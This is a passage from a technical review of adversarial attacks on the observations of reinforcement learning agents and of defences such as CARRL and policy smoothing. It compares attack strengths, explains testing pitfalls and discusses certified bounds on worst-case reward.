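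Russo and Proutiere found that the gradient attack hardly affected their two continuous-action agents. It reduced reward by 1% on a continuous version of mountain car and not at all on a lunar landing task, while the learned attack reduced it by about 10% and 18%. They attribute this to smooth policies, and they prove a limit on the damage, proportional to the greatest change that an allowed observation can make in the agent's distribution over actions. But when an agent outputs a single action, as DDPG does, even a slight change of action counts as the largest possible change in that distribution, so the limit does not explain the result for DDPG. The vanishing slope may be part of the reason.

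Sun and colleagues also attacked four simulated walking and running robots trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method for policy networks. All the attacks on a given robot had the same limit. The first attack in the table, from Zhang and colleagues, pushes the agent's actions as far as possible from its usual ones without considering their value.

| Robot | Limit | No attack | Largest change of action | Robust SARSA | Zhang and Chen's learned adversary | PA-AD |
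|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker | 0.05 | 4,472 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

Robust SARSA did more damage than the largest change of action on all four robots, so even a learned estimate of value is a useful guide. Both trained adversaries did even more damage. The newest attack for continuous actions that Schott and colleagues cover, Distribution-Aware Projected Gradient Descent (Duan et al., 2025), changes the action without estimating its value, as the largest change of action does. It takes many small steps that make the agent's distribution over actions less similar to the undisturbed one.

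The figures for trained adversaries come from extensive tuning. PA-AD's figures are from the strongest of 50 trained attackers, each of which took 1.4 to 3.8 hours to train on a graphics processor. Sun and colleagues tried 216 combinations of training settings on Walker, where the robot usually scores 4,472. With Zhang and Chen's adversary, only one combination reduced the score to between 1,000 and 2,000, and most left it between 4,000 and 4,500. With PA-AD, about a fifth of the combinations reduced it below 2,000. A tester who trained Zhang and Chen's adversary once, with untuned settings, would probably have concluded that small errors in the observations hardly affect this robot.

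## What happened when trained policies were tested with it?

FGST needs no training, so a tester can run it on a finished policy immediately. Lütjens and colleagues did this with the collision-avoidance robot in 2019. Everett and colleagues repeated the test in 2020 and added cartpole. In both tasks, the undefended agent lost a large part of its reward when given small false readings, and the CARRL defense recovered much of the loss.

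### The test procedure

The agent trains on true observations only. During the test, the attacker runs FGST on the true state at every step, and the agent acts on the perturbed observation. The tester records each episode's total reward and, for the robot, whether it hit the pedestrian, then averages these over many episodes. The tester repeats this for each attack size. At size zero the agent sees the true state, which gives the baseline.

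Each false observation starts from the current true state, so the errors do not accumulate over an episode, but the pedestrian's reported position can jump between steps. With a limit of 0.23 metres, a change in the perturbation's sign from one step to the next moves the reported position by 0.46 metres in one coordinate, on top of the pedestrian's real motion. A plain DQN has no memory of earlier observations, so it cannot detect these jumps.

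Both papers also ran the tests with random noise in place of FGST. The noise shifts each input by an amount drawn uniformly between −σ and σ.

### How CARRL chooses an action

CARRL is an extra layer on a trained DQN. It changes how the agent picks an action and leaves the network alone. The agent knows that its observation may be wrong by up to ε_rob in each input, so the true state could lie anywhere in a box around the observation. For each action, CARRL computes a guaranteed lower bound on the Q-value over that box, using the fast relaxation that an earlier section described, and takes the action with the highest bound:

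a_CARRL = argmax over a of Q_l(s_adv, a)

Here s_adv is the observation the agent received, and Q_l is the lower bound.

The invented agent with three actions illustrates the rule. Its action values are Q₁ = 1 + s₂, Q₂ = 0.6 − 2s₂ and Q₃ = 0.5 + 2s₁. The true state is (0, 0), but FGST with an attack size of 0.6 makes the agent observe (0.6, 0.6). The robustness setting is also 0.6.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
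|---|---|---|---|
| Value at the true state | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Value at the false observation | 1.6 | −0.6 | 1.7 |
| Lowest value in the box around the false observation | 1.0 | −1.8 | 0.5 |

The nominal policy takes action 3, the worst one, while CARRL takes action 1, the best. Action 3 looks good at the false observation only because its value rises steeply with s₁, and CARRL subtracts more from actions whose values are more sensitive to uncertain inputs. In this example, any robustness setting above 0.1 undoes an attack of 0.6, so the defence does not always need a box as large as the attacker's.

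With a robustness setting of zero, the box shrinks to a point and CARRL takes the same action as the plain DQN, so the tests could include the undefended agent as the zero setting. They varied the attack size and the robustness setting separately, since a real agent would not know how large an attack to expect. The 2019 version needed about 20 milliseconds per decision because it ran the network for each of the 11 headings in turn. The 2020 version computes bounds for all the actions in parallel.

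### Collision avoidance

The robot's network had two layers of 64 units and trained for 400,000 steps among pedestrians that stood still, walked straight to their goals or helped to avoid collisions with the robot. The share of random exploratory actions fell from about 50% to about 5%. Everett and colleagues chose the training settings with 100 rounds of automated search for the highest reward on undisturbed observations, so the process did not favour networks that cope with false readings.

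The 2020 attack tests used only a pedestrian who walks straight ahead at constant speed and never gives way, so the robot had to do all the avoiding. The strongest attack shifted each of the pedestrian's reported coordinates by 0.23 metres, which put the reported position 0.33 metres off. Lütjens and colleagues illustrate a scene in which the robot and the pedestrian each have a radius of 0.5 metres. With that error, a robot that passes the reported pedestrian with 0.3 metres to spare can hit the real one.

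Each data point covers 500 episodes, 100 for each of five random seeds. As the attack size grew, the undefended robot collided far more often and its average reward fell steeply. Uniform noise had the same two effects at larger sizes, up to 0.55 metres in the 2019 paper. With CARRL, raising the robustness setting made collisions less frequent for attacks and noise of every size. It also increased the reward at first, most under the strongest disturbances. When the observations were correct, a small robustness setting reduced the reward only slightly.

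Collisions and reward then parted ways. In the 2020 tests, the reward increased up to a robustness setting of about 0.1 and dropped sharply beyond about 0.2. Lütjens and colleagues had already seen it drop beyond about 0.1. The reward scheme explains how the robot can collide less and earn less. Without discounting, it gives

average reward = (share of episodes that reach the goal) − 0.25 × (share that end in a collision)

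A robot that reaches the goal in 80% of episodes and collides in the rest averages 0.75, while one that never collides but reaches the goal in only 60% averages 0.60. The second robot would rank higher on collision counts alone, and a robot that drove away every time would also have no collisions.

At a robustness setting of 2.0, the robot drove away from the pedestrian and never reached its goal, even though its observations were correct. If the pedestrian could be anywhere within two metres of its reported position, every heading towards the goal might lead to a collision, so turning away has the best worst-case outcome. The same reasoning applies at each step, so the robot keeps driving away.

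Lütjens and colleagues mainly blame the network, because a large box contains states that the robot rarely met in training, where the Q-values are unreliable and CARRL's bounds on them are not very informative. They add that a robot with perfect Q-values could also stop or flee if every action might end in a collision, which is known as the freezing robot problem. The experiments don't separate the two causes. A more obvious defence, which treats the pedestrian as larger than it is, was even more cautious. In the two scenes Everett and colleagues examined, it gave every action a lower value than CARRL's bounds did.

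### Cartpole

In cartpole, the agent earns 1 for every time step the pole stays up, to a maximum of 200. The 2019 paper tested this task with noise only, and tests with FGST followed a year later. In both years, the disturbance applied equally to all four inputs.

| Test | Size of disturbance | Undisturbed reward | Disturbed, no defence | Disturbed, with CARRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, uniform noise | 0.25 | 199 | 141 | 180 (ε_rob = 0.05) |
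| 2020, uniform noise | 0.5 | 200 | 145 | some of the loss recovered |
| 2020, FGST | 0.075 | 200 | 105 | 200 (ε_rob = 0.1) |

FGST did more damage than noise whose limit was nearly seven times as large. CARRL restored the agent's reward from about half the maximum to the maximum. Because the reward is capped at 200, several robustness settings may tie for best, and the table can't show how close the defended agent came to dropping the pole. Large robustness settings made the reward fall steeply for every size of attack and noise, as they had for the robot.

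A simplified model shows what FGST does to this agent. Let D be the Q-value of pushing right minus that of pushing left, and suppose it is linear in the inputs, with slopes g₁ to g₄. The agent pushes right when D is positive. FGST always moves the inputs so as to bring D towards zero and past it, and the agent perceives

D − ε·(|g₁| + |g₂| + |g₃| + |g₄|) if D is positive, and D + ε·(|g₁| + |g₂| + |g₃| + |g₄|) if D is negative

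The attack therefore makes the agent push the wrong way throughout a band of nearly balanced states, where the true D is closer to zero than ε times the sum of the slopes' absolute values. The agent pushes the right way everywhere else, so it recovers after leaving the band if the pole can still be saved. This would explain why a modest increase in attack size could turn a harmless wobble into a fall.

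### Length, direction and luck

Uniform noise differs from FGST in both length and direction, since it usually moves an input by less than the limit and picks the direction at random. Comparing the two with the same limit therefore doesn't show how much of FGST's extra damage comes from its choice of direction.

Noise at random corners of the box would separate the two effects. It moves every input by the full limit, like FGST, but picks each sign by the toss of a coin. For the linear gap D with n equally steep slopes of size 1, and a disturbance limit of ε, the typical (root-mean-square) shift in D is:

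| Disturbance | General formula | 2 inputs | 4 inputs | 28,224 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | ε√(n/3) | 0.82ε | 1.15ε | 97ε |
| Random corners | ε√n | 1.41ε | 2ε | 168ε |
| FGST's step | εn | 2ε | 4ε | 28,224ε |

Switching from uniform noise to random corners multiplies the shift by about 1.7, however many inputs there are. Switching from random corners to FGST's corner multiplies it by √n for n inputs, which is 1.4 for the robot's two adjustable inputs, 2 for cartpole and 168 for an Atari screen. The gain from direction is smaller when the slopes are unequal. So for the robot, length may account for at least as much of FGST's advantage over noise as direction does.

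This calculation does not explain the cartpole result. Under the linear model, noise of size 0.5 typically shifts D at least 1.9 times as far as an attack of 0.075, yet the agent lasted 145 steps under noise and 105 under the attack. The likely reason is that noise helps as often as it harms. A random error that causes a wrong push is gone at the next step, and the agent corrects the mistake, whereas FGST opposes the agent's preference at every step. The linear model is also only a rough guide, since noise of 0.5 can misreport the pole's angle by 29 degrees and the game ends when the pole tilts 12 degrees. A tester could add another control, a random corner that stays the same for a whole episode, to imitate a badly calibrated sensor.

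*Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning based Energy Management Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2020) made the comparison with random corners, but for an untargeted attack. The DQN it tested manages the battery of an electric delivery truck, which has a small engine for recharging. The network's inputs are seven numbers scaled to between 0 and 1, including the distance driven, the battery's charge and the position. It chooses among five changes to the expected length of the trip, and a longer expected trip makes the engine run sooner. The test replayed 52 recorded trips of 38 to 57 miles, with ten runs for each size of noise.

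At equal size, one step of the fast gradient sign method lowered the average score more than uniform noise or random corners did. Random corners have the same length as the gradient step, so the direction must have mattered in this task, even with only seven inputs. A gradient attack that limits the straight-line length of the change made the truck burn 2.65 litres on one trip that needed no fuel. On a longer trip, the sign step with a limit of 0.02 made the agent shorten the expected distance when it should have lengthened it to keep the battery from running low.

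The truck study also suggests that FGST may not need access to the network's weights. An attacker can estimate the gradient by nudging each input up and down and watching how the outputs change, which takes two queries per input, or 14 for the truck. Wang and colleagues found that the sign step did nearly the same damage with this estimate as with the true gradient. The estimate should also work for FGST, whose loss uses the same outputs. It requires the Q-values, however, so an attacker who sees only the chosen action could not use it in this form.

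### Matching the defence to the attack

For each disturbance, Lütjens and colleagues found the robustness setting that gave the highest reward. In the collision task, the best setting rose linearly with the size of the FGST attack but showed no correlation with the noise. In a later paper, Everett and colleagues report a strong correlation under attack and a weaker one under noise, rather than none. In cartpole, the best setting was close to the attack size under FGST and smaller than σ under noise.

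Both papers offer the same explanation. FGST puts the false observation on the edge of the box, so an attack of size 0.2 always changes each affected input by 0.2, while noise of size 0.2 falls somewhere inside. Noise rarely brings every input near the limit at once, which explains why the best robustness setting is smaller under noise. It doesn't explain why the best setting isn't correlated with the size of the noise. If only the size of the error mattered, doubling the noise would still double the typical error, and the best setting should rise too, only more slowly. Another cause may be that noise hurts the agent less. The reward would then change little from one robustness setting to the next, and the best setting would depend partly on which episodes were in the test.

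The result also affects how an engineer would set the defence for an ordinary sensor. Everett and colleagues suggest that for a sensor with bell-shaped errors, a robustness setting of two standard deviations covers the worst case with 95% confidence. Uniform noise between −σ and σ has a standard deviation of 0.58σ, so the same rule would give 1.15σ, which is larger than any possible error. In cartpole, the setting that earned the most reward was below σ. A setting that covers nearly every error is therefore too cautious to maximise the agent's average reward, although a safety engineer may still want it.

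### Tests in the same papers that did not use FGST

The 2020 paper also reports results on Pong, but these come from an attacker that Everett and colleagues designed by hand, not from FGST. This attacker moves the ball down by up to seven pixels at every step, regardless of what the agent would do, which makes the agent place its paddle too low. It doesn't use the network's gradient or its Q-values.

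Over 50 games for each combination of settings, the undefended agent's score fell as the shift grew. With CARRL, the score peaked when the robustness setting was about the same as the attack size and fell at higher settings. The defence had an advantage in this test because it considered only upward corrections to the ball's position, so the direction of the attack was built into it. A pixel attack with FGST on the same network would have been a different and probably harder test, because it could alter all 28,224 inputs.

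Another test left the observations alone and changed the pedestrian's behaviour. Once per second, the pedestrian chose at random whether to aim for the spot where the robot was heading or walk straight to its own goal. Collisions rose as it aimed for the robot more often. CARRL reduced them, because a robot that allows for errors in the pedestrian's position keeps a greater distance. The gain in reward was smaller than under FGST, but a robustness setting above zero earned the most reward against every hostile pedestrian. CARRL's larger margin therefore helps against more than false readings, and its success under FGST may not depend on inferring the pedestrian's true position.

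### One trained network per task

The random seeds in these tests vary the scenarios but not the training. In the collision task, they set the starting points, goals and sizes of the robot and the pedestrian. In cartpole, the 200 seeds set the starting conditions. The papers describe a single trained policy for each experiment.

The spread around each collision curve is the standard deviation of the five seeds' averages. If a robot collides in 10% of episodes, averages of 100 episodes vary by about 3 percentage points through chance alone, and the average of all 500 episodes is accurate to about 1.3 percentage points. The scenarios therefore measure one robot's collision rate fairly precisely, but they can't show whether another robot, trained the same way from different initial weights, would be equally fragile.

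The two cartpole experiments suggest that the difference could be large. The 2019 network lost 58 points under noise of size 0.25. The 2020 network had the same number of layers and units but lost 55 points under noise of size 0.5. The papers do not discuss this discrepancy, which may come from the training, the software or the test conditions. Anyone repeating the FGST tests could train several policies per task, as Huang and colleagues did for their Atari games. This would take little computing because the networks are small.

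### Later tests of the same kind

Few later studies seem to have used FGST, and most closely related attacks use a different target, number of steps or loss. *Gimitest* (2026), a tool for testing reinforcement learning policies, uses the untargeted step of Huang and colleagues for adversarial testing.

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to FGST's aim. It tests a policy that controls HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with continuous actions, over a range of perturbation sizes. One of its attacks takes a single gradient step to lower the critic's value of the agent's action, the objective that Pattanaik and colleagues used. The paper calls this attack untargeted because it does not aim for a particular action, but like FGST it relies on the agent's own estimate of harm. The other two attacks are a random perturbation, which is the control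 that a gradient attack has to beat, and a step towards a randomly chosen action near the agent's usual one. *SAJA* (2025), a study of attacks on teams of agents, uses random corners as its control, as the truck study did.

*Less is More* (2024) attacked several trained driving policies and compared one-step and multi-step ways of computing the false observation. The policy trained with PPO crashed in 10% of episodes without an attack. The paper's method attacked fewer than three times per episode on average and raised the crash rate to 96%, with either one step or several. A baseline that attacked about 26 times per episode caused crashes in only 46% of episodes with one step and 39% with several. For this policy, when the attacker acted and what it aimed for mattered much more than the number of gradient steps.

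The same holds for four Atari games in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Its agents learned with A2C, which trains a policy network alongside a critic. The table gives the average reward under three kinds of attack, each in a one-step and a ten-step version. Two attacks push the agent's choice as far as possible from its usual one, and the third uses the critic.

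| Attack | Qbert | Pong | Space Invaders | Beam Rider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13,564 | 21 | 634 | 15,222 |
| Random noise | 14,394 | 21 | 459 | 14,939 |
| Critic, one step | 168 | −21 | 150 | 208 |
| Critic, ten steps | 437 | −21 | 148 | 248 |
| Change of action (deterministic), one step | 193 | −21 | 109 | 280 |
| Change of action (deterministic), ten steps | 412 | −21 | 140 | 416 |
| Change of action (stochastic), one step | 156 | −21 | 183 | 529 |
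| Change of action (stochastic), ten steps | 341 | −20.8 | 133 | 586 |

In 10 of the 12 comparisons, one step lowered the reward at least as much as ten. Both exceptions were in Space Invaders, where scores vary widely between games. The extra steps probably didn't help more because the attacker optimises a stand-in for the reward, and getting closer to its optimum need not lower the reward further. Random noise of the same size had no measurable effect in Qbert and Pong. The agents were undefended, so the table gives little evidence of how the two methods would compare against a policy trained to resist attacks.

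*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) attacks DQN agents on tasks that include cartpole and Pong, using an attacker that addresses two weaknesses of FGST. The attacker considers only actions valued well below the best one, and picks the lowest-valued of those it can make the agent take. If it can't make the agent take any of them, it leaves the observation unchanged and saves its allowance for later. The attack takes many steps and limits the L2 norm of the change, so its results don't carry over to FGST. Sun and colleagues use the name MinQ for attacks that minimise the agent's own Q-values, and more tests comparable to FGST can be found under that name.

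The name CARRL can also mislead, because *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) uses it for an unrelated method that trains a driving policy against a learned attacker. The lab that developed the original CARRL has a project page, *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep RL* (Everett and Lütjens), which still listed the software as under release review in July 2026. The collision-avoidance simulator has been public since 2020, but anyone repeating the robot tests would need to train a network and write the attack and the defence from the formulas.

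## Can a policy pass this test and still be fragile?

Yes, because FGST tries only one false observation in each state. The worst attacker may use any observation in the box, including the one FGST picks, and so lowers the expected reward at least as far. The reward an agent earns under FGST is therefore an upper bound on its reward in the worst case. A guarantee bounds the same quantity from below:

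guaranteed reward ≤ expected reward under the worst attacker ≤ expected reward under any attack of the same size

A successful attack reveals a weakness by lowering the upper bound on the policy's worst-case performance, but a failed attack leaves that bound unchanged. In the cartpole test, the undefended agent lasted 105 steps on average under FGST, so the worst attacker of that size would hold it to about 105 or fewer. The agent with CARRL lasted 200 steps, the maximum episode length, so the result doesn't show how badly it could do against a better attack.

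A tester who runs several attacks can keep the lowest average reward, which is still an upper bound on the policy's worst-case reward. With many attacks and few episodes, the lowest average is partly luck, so it is safer to repeat the most damaging attack on new episodes. In a random environment, picking the lowest reward separately for each episode is a mistake because it in effect lets the attacker know random outcomes in advance, and the result can fall below the true worst case.

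The worst-case reward cannot rise as the attack grows, because each larger box contains the smaller ones. Measured rewards sometimes do rise. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a Freeway agent scored 33.2 without an attack, 33.35 under a small attack and 33.4 under one three times as large. The increases are small enough to be chance, but the paper's explanation is that the attack only tried to change the agent's actions, and a changed action is sometimes better. When the measured reward rises, the tester can report the lower reward from the smaller attack for the larger size too.

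### When the network bends inside the box

FGST's single step can overshoot if the network's output is nonlinear between the true state and the edge of the box. Suppose an agent observes one number *s*, whose true value is 0, and has two actions. The network gives the better action a value of 0.7 for every *s*, and the worse action a value of 0.5 + s − 2·max(0, s − 0.3), which rises until s = 0.3 and then falls.

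| Attack size | False observation under FGST | Value of the better action there | Value of the worse action there | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | better |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | worse |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | better |

A tester who tried only 0.1 and 0.5 would conclude that the agent is safe at both sizes, although any reading between 0.2 and 0.4 fools it.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, measured how nonlinear image classifiers are. Their method, ExactLine, divides a straight line through the input space into the pieces on which a ReLU network is exactly linear. They compared lines from test images to their FGSM-altered versions with lines in random directions. In one set of classifiers with ordinary training, the FGSM lines had a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of length as the random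 lines. The gradient along the FGSM lines differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average.

These figures come from successful attacks, in which the network misclassified the altered images. A bend makes the linear prediction inaccurate, but FGSM can still succeed because it needs only the signs to be right. In the same experiments, networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer pieces for the same change in input. FGST's linear approximation may therefore be better for some defended policies than for undefended ones.

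ExactLine could also improve the test. Based on the networks' layers and units, a straight line crosses at most 25 linear pieces of the cartpole network and 4,225 of the collision network. Every Q-value is linear within each piece, so a tester can calculate exactly where along the line the agent would switch to its worst action. This would catch the overshoot in the table but not the attack that FGST missed in the three-action example, because the observations that make that attack succeed lie off the line.

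### Gradients that lead nowhere

Some defences make the gradient useless without removing the observations that fool the agent. For example, if an agent rounds each input to one of 16 levels, a tiny change usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and FGST returns the true state. But a change that crosses a rounding boundary still shifts the network's input by a whole level. An attacker can get around this defence by leaving out the rounding when computing the gradient and putting it back when checking the result.

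Everett and colleagues note that many defences with impressive test results fail against more sophisticated attacks. They cite two 2018 papers, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner and *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* by Uesato and colleagues. Oikarinen and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Tramèr and colleagues in which stronger attacks broke all 13 published defences it examined.

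Reinforcement learning may itself produce gradients that are unhelpful to an attacker. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared image classifiers trained by rewarding correct guesses with classifiers trained on labels in the usual way. Under a multi-step gradient attack, a six-layer network kept 56% accuracy on CIFAR-10 photos with reward training and 5% with ordinary training. Reward training lowered accuracy on clean images by two to three percentage points. The reward-trained networks had smaller gradients, whose direction changed erratically from point to point, but altered images computed on ordinary networks still fooled them.

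These classifiers make a single decision and receive their reward immediately, so the finding may not carry over to a DQN. If it does, the erratic gradient direction would affect FGST, but the small gradients would not, because FGST uses only their signs. A tester can look for the problem with random search, which needs no gradient and works well when the attacker can change only a few inputs. A more complex method is to train a second network to imitate the policy, use the copy to compute a false observation, and present that observation to the original agent.

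If the copied attack fails, that is also weak evidence that the policy is robust. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that FGSM does relatively well on simulated control tasks when the attacker has the policy's weights, but much worse when the attacker has to use a substitute.

### One step against many

A multi-step attack measures the slope again after every small move. In its targeted form it repeats

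s⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = clip[ s⁽ᵏ⁾ − α ⊙ sign(∇ₛL(s⁽ᵏ⁾)) ], starting from the true state

where α is the step size and the clip moves any input that has left the box back to its limit. This is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, a library for testing policies, use ten steps of one tenth of the attack size by default. If the signs never change, ten such steps end at FGST's corner. In the example with one input, the signs do change. At an attack size of 0.5, the reading climbs to 0.3 and then hovers around it, so the attack succeeds where FGST overshoots.

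A multi-step attack can also miss a perturbation that would change the policy's action. In the three-action example with an attack size of 0.3, the default ten steps end at (0.30, 0.12), where action 1 still beats action 3 by 1.12 to 1.10. Twenty steps of half the length end at (0.30, 0.09), where action 3 wins by 1.10 to 1.09. Because the outcome depends on the step size, a failed multi-step attack, like a failed single-step attack, does not rule out a successful attack of the same size.

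Kurakin and colleagues found that attacks with many steps do far more damage to image classifiers than attacks with one. The results for policies are mixed. Ten steps did more damage than one in only 2 of the 12 comparisons in the 2021 Atari study, but ten steps with momentum did clearly more damage to Sun and colleagues' Seaquest agent.

*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026), which attacks a DQN that manages an electricity grid, describes PGD as a "universal" first-order adversary and FGSM as a weaker one. That is reasonable as a ranking of how well the two methods minimise a loss, but the loss is only a stand-in for the reward. Mohan and colleagues credit Pattanaik and colleagues with showing that iterative attacks often beat single-step ones. However, Pattanaik and colleagues' experiments on cartpole and mountain car suggest the opposite, since trying many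 step lengths along one gradient did more damage than following the gradient over several steps.

A tester has reason to run multi-step attacks as well as FGST. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, so a ten-step attack takes about ten times as long as FGST. The tester can also check the policy at each intermediate point and keep the most harmful one.

### An attack on the rule CARRL uses

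FGST works on the Q-values, while CARRL compares lower bounds, so the tests in both papers aimed the attack at a rule that the defended agent did not follow. An adaptive attack would aim at the bounds:

L(s) = −log of the worst action's share in softmax(Q_l(s, ·))

The target remains the nominally worst action. The attacker differentiates the bounds with respect to the observation, using the agent's own robustness setting or, if that setting is unknown, trying several. Standard software can compute these derivatives because CARRL calculates its bounds from a formula with a usable gradient at almost every point.

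With the three-action agent, for example, CARRL took the best action under FGST when the attack size and robustness setting were both 0.6. The table shows that case and two attacks on the bounds.

| Attack | False observation | Lower bounds for actions 1, 2 and 3 | Action CARRL takes | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGST | (0.6, 0.6) | 1.0, −1.8, 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| One adaptive step | (0.6, −0.6) | −0.2, 0.6, 0.5 | 2 | 0.4 |
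| Exact search on the bounds | (0.6, −0.2) | 0.2, −0.2, 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 |

The agent in this example passes the FGST test, but another perturbation of the same size can make it take its worst action. Its network is linear, which makes the bounds exact, so a better bounding method would not help.

We can't infer from this how much the real results would change. In cartpole, with its two actions, an adaptive step may often coincide with FGST's. Wherever the network is linear across the agent's box, CARRL only subtracts a constant from each Q-value, so the gap between the two actions' bounds has the same slopes as the gap between their Q-values. The two attacks can differ when there are 11 headings, or when undecided units alter the slopes.

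An adaptive attacker could also exploit CARRL's caution, which makes the robot flee from the pedestrian when the robustness setting is large. A false reading that placed the pedestrian nearer to the robot's path might make it flee at a smaller setting too. The robot would then earn 0 instead of 1, losing nearly as much reward as it would in a collision.

### What CARRL's certificate covers

The reply to all this is that CARRL does not rest on test results alone. At each step the agent can compute a certificate, a limit on how much value it gives up by acting on a possibly false observation:

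Q(s₀, best action) − Q(s₀, a_CARRL) ≤ max over a of Q_u(s_adv, a) − Q_l(s_adv, a_CARRL)

Q_u is an upper bound on the Q-value over the agent's box, computed the same way as the lower bound Q_l. The inequality holds because the true state lies in the box around the observation. In that state, the best action's value is at most the largest upper bound, and the chosen action's value is at least its lower bound. This argument doesn't depend on how the attacker found the observation, so the certificate also covers adaptive attacks.

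The certificate can still be too loose to be useful. In the last row of the table above, the largest upper bound is 2.9 and the chosen action's lower bound is 0.5, so the certificate guarantees only that the loss is at most 2.4, even though the agent lost 0.5, the most it can lose in that state.

The certificate also requires the robustness setting to be at least the attack size. The cartpole test met this condition, with a setting of 0.1 and an attack size of 0.075. In the collision task, the reward fell sharply at settings above about 0.2, so a setting high enough to cover the strongest attack, 0.23, would have reduced the robot's reward.

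The values in the certificate are the network's estimates. Everett and colleagues assume in their derivation that training has reached the optimal values, but concede that in practice it will not. If every estimate is within α of the true value, they suggest widening each bound by α. The certificate then grows by 2α and the chosen action stays the same, but nobody knows α for a typical trained network.

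*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* criticises CARRL on this ground, and also for guaranteeing something about each step but nothing about the reward of an episode. The second criticism needs qualifying, because if the Q-values were the true values of the undisturbed policy, the expected loss over an attacked episode would equal the sum of the discounted losses at each step, by a standard identity in reinforcement learning. In the earlier example with a trap, the attacker took 1 from the agent at the first step and 12 at the second, for a total loss of 13.

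Per-step limits could therefore add up to a limit on the whole episode, but that limit would quickly become too large to be useful. Returns in the collision task range from −0.25 to 1. If the certificate limited the loss to 0.2 per step, the total limit would exceed that range after seven steps.

### Following the worst action the bounds allow

Greedy Worst-Case Reward (GWC), which Oikarinen and colleagues proposed, is a score for a whole episode that uses bounds in place of an attack. At each true state the tester

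1. computes lower and upper bounds on every action's Q-value over the box of allowed observations;
2. lists the actions whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound, since the attacker might be able to trigger any of these;
3. forces the listed action with the lowest Q-value, collects the reward and moves to the next state.

This method resembles the adversary that picks the lowest-valued reachable action, but it uses quick bounds instead of an exact search. Misleading gradients don't affect it, and its computation grows only linearly with episode length.

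The GWC estimate can be too low, because loose bounds include actions that no observation triggers, or too high, because the lowest-valued action is not always the most damaging one. In the trap example, GWC would force the action worth −1 and miss the route to −10.

Absolute Worst-Case Reward (AWC) avoids the second error by trying every sequence of listed actions and keeping the lowest total. It is a true lower bound if both the policy and the environment are deterministic, but two possible actions at each of 80 steps would give about 10²⁴ sequences. The paper compared the two scores by whether the agent reached its first point in the first 80 steps of Freeway. They agreed on every episode at three of five attack sizes. At the other two, they agreed on 37 of 40 episodes, and GWC was too optimistic on the remaining three. The scores agreed well on this short task with one simple goal, but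 longer games leave more room for GWC to miss a worse sequence.

The next table compares GWC with a ten-step untargeted attack of the same size, 1/255 of the brightness range. Zhang and colleagues trained the SA-DQN agent to keep its actions steady under attack. RADIAL, Oikarinen and colleagues' own training method, penalises a network when the bounds of a good action and a much worse one overlap. Each figure is an average over 20 games.

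| Agent and game | No attack | Ten-step attack | GWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard A3C, Pong | 21 | 21 | −21 |
| Standard A3C, Bank Heist | 1,109 | 1,102.5 | 0.5 |
| SA-DQN, Road Runner | 45,870 | 44,300 | 0 |
| RADIAL-A3C, Bank Heist | 1,036.5 | 975 | 851.5 |
| RADIAL-DQN, Road Runner | 44,495 | 44,445 | 45,770 |

The first three agents lose almost no score under the attack, while their GWC scores are at or near the lowest possible. The table doesn't show whether the attack missed serious weaknesses or the bounds are loose, as they often are for networks trained only for reward. The standard A3C agent did fall to −17.85 in Pong when the attack was five times as large. For the two RADIAL agents, the attack and the bounds give similar scores, so there is much less room for an undiscovered weakness. The 45,770 is higher than the undisturbed score only by chance, since its standard error is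 about 1,600.

Zhang and colleagues measured robustness by the share of steps at which bounds prove that the agent's action cannot change. Oikarinen and colleagues object that one changed action early in a game can lead to an entirely different outcome. Their RADIAL-DQN agent scored only 0.89 on this measure in Pong but still won every point under GWC.

### A floor under the total reward

Policy smoothing gives a guarantee on the reward itself, without using Q-values. The agent adds fresh random noise to every observation before acting on it. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the agent also trains with it. An attacker's small shift is then hard to distinguish from the noise, which limits how much it can change the outcome. If the noisy agent succeeds with probability p when nobody interferes, then under attack it succeeds with probability at least

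Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. B is the attacker's budget, the straight-line length of all the changes over the whole episode taken together. An agent that wins 99% of its games undisturbed is certain to win at least 91% if B equals σ, 63% if B is 2σ, and 25% if B is 3σ.

A similar formula existed for images, but an attacker on an agent can watch how the noise has affected the game so far and adjust. The paper's main proof shows that even the worst adaptive attacker can do no more damage to the bound than one who spends the entire budget on a single number in the first observation. For games with a range of scores, the paper bounds the probability of each score in this way and combines the results.

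The policy smoothing experiments used 10,000 episodes per setting to compute floors, which are minimum rewards guaranteed with 95% confidence. In cartpole and in a version of Pong that ends after one point, the smoothed agent's floor was higher than the measured reward of an undefended agent under attack. This comparison is fair evidence for the defence, because a stronger attack could only lower the undefended agent's reward further. The floors for a full game of Pong were poor, since the guarantee does not scale to longer games. The smoothed agents did much better than their floors when attacked, and it is unclear whether the floors were loose or the attack was weak.

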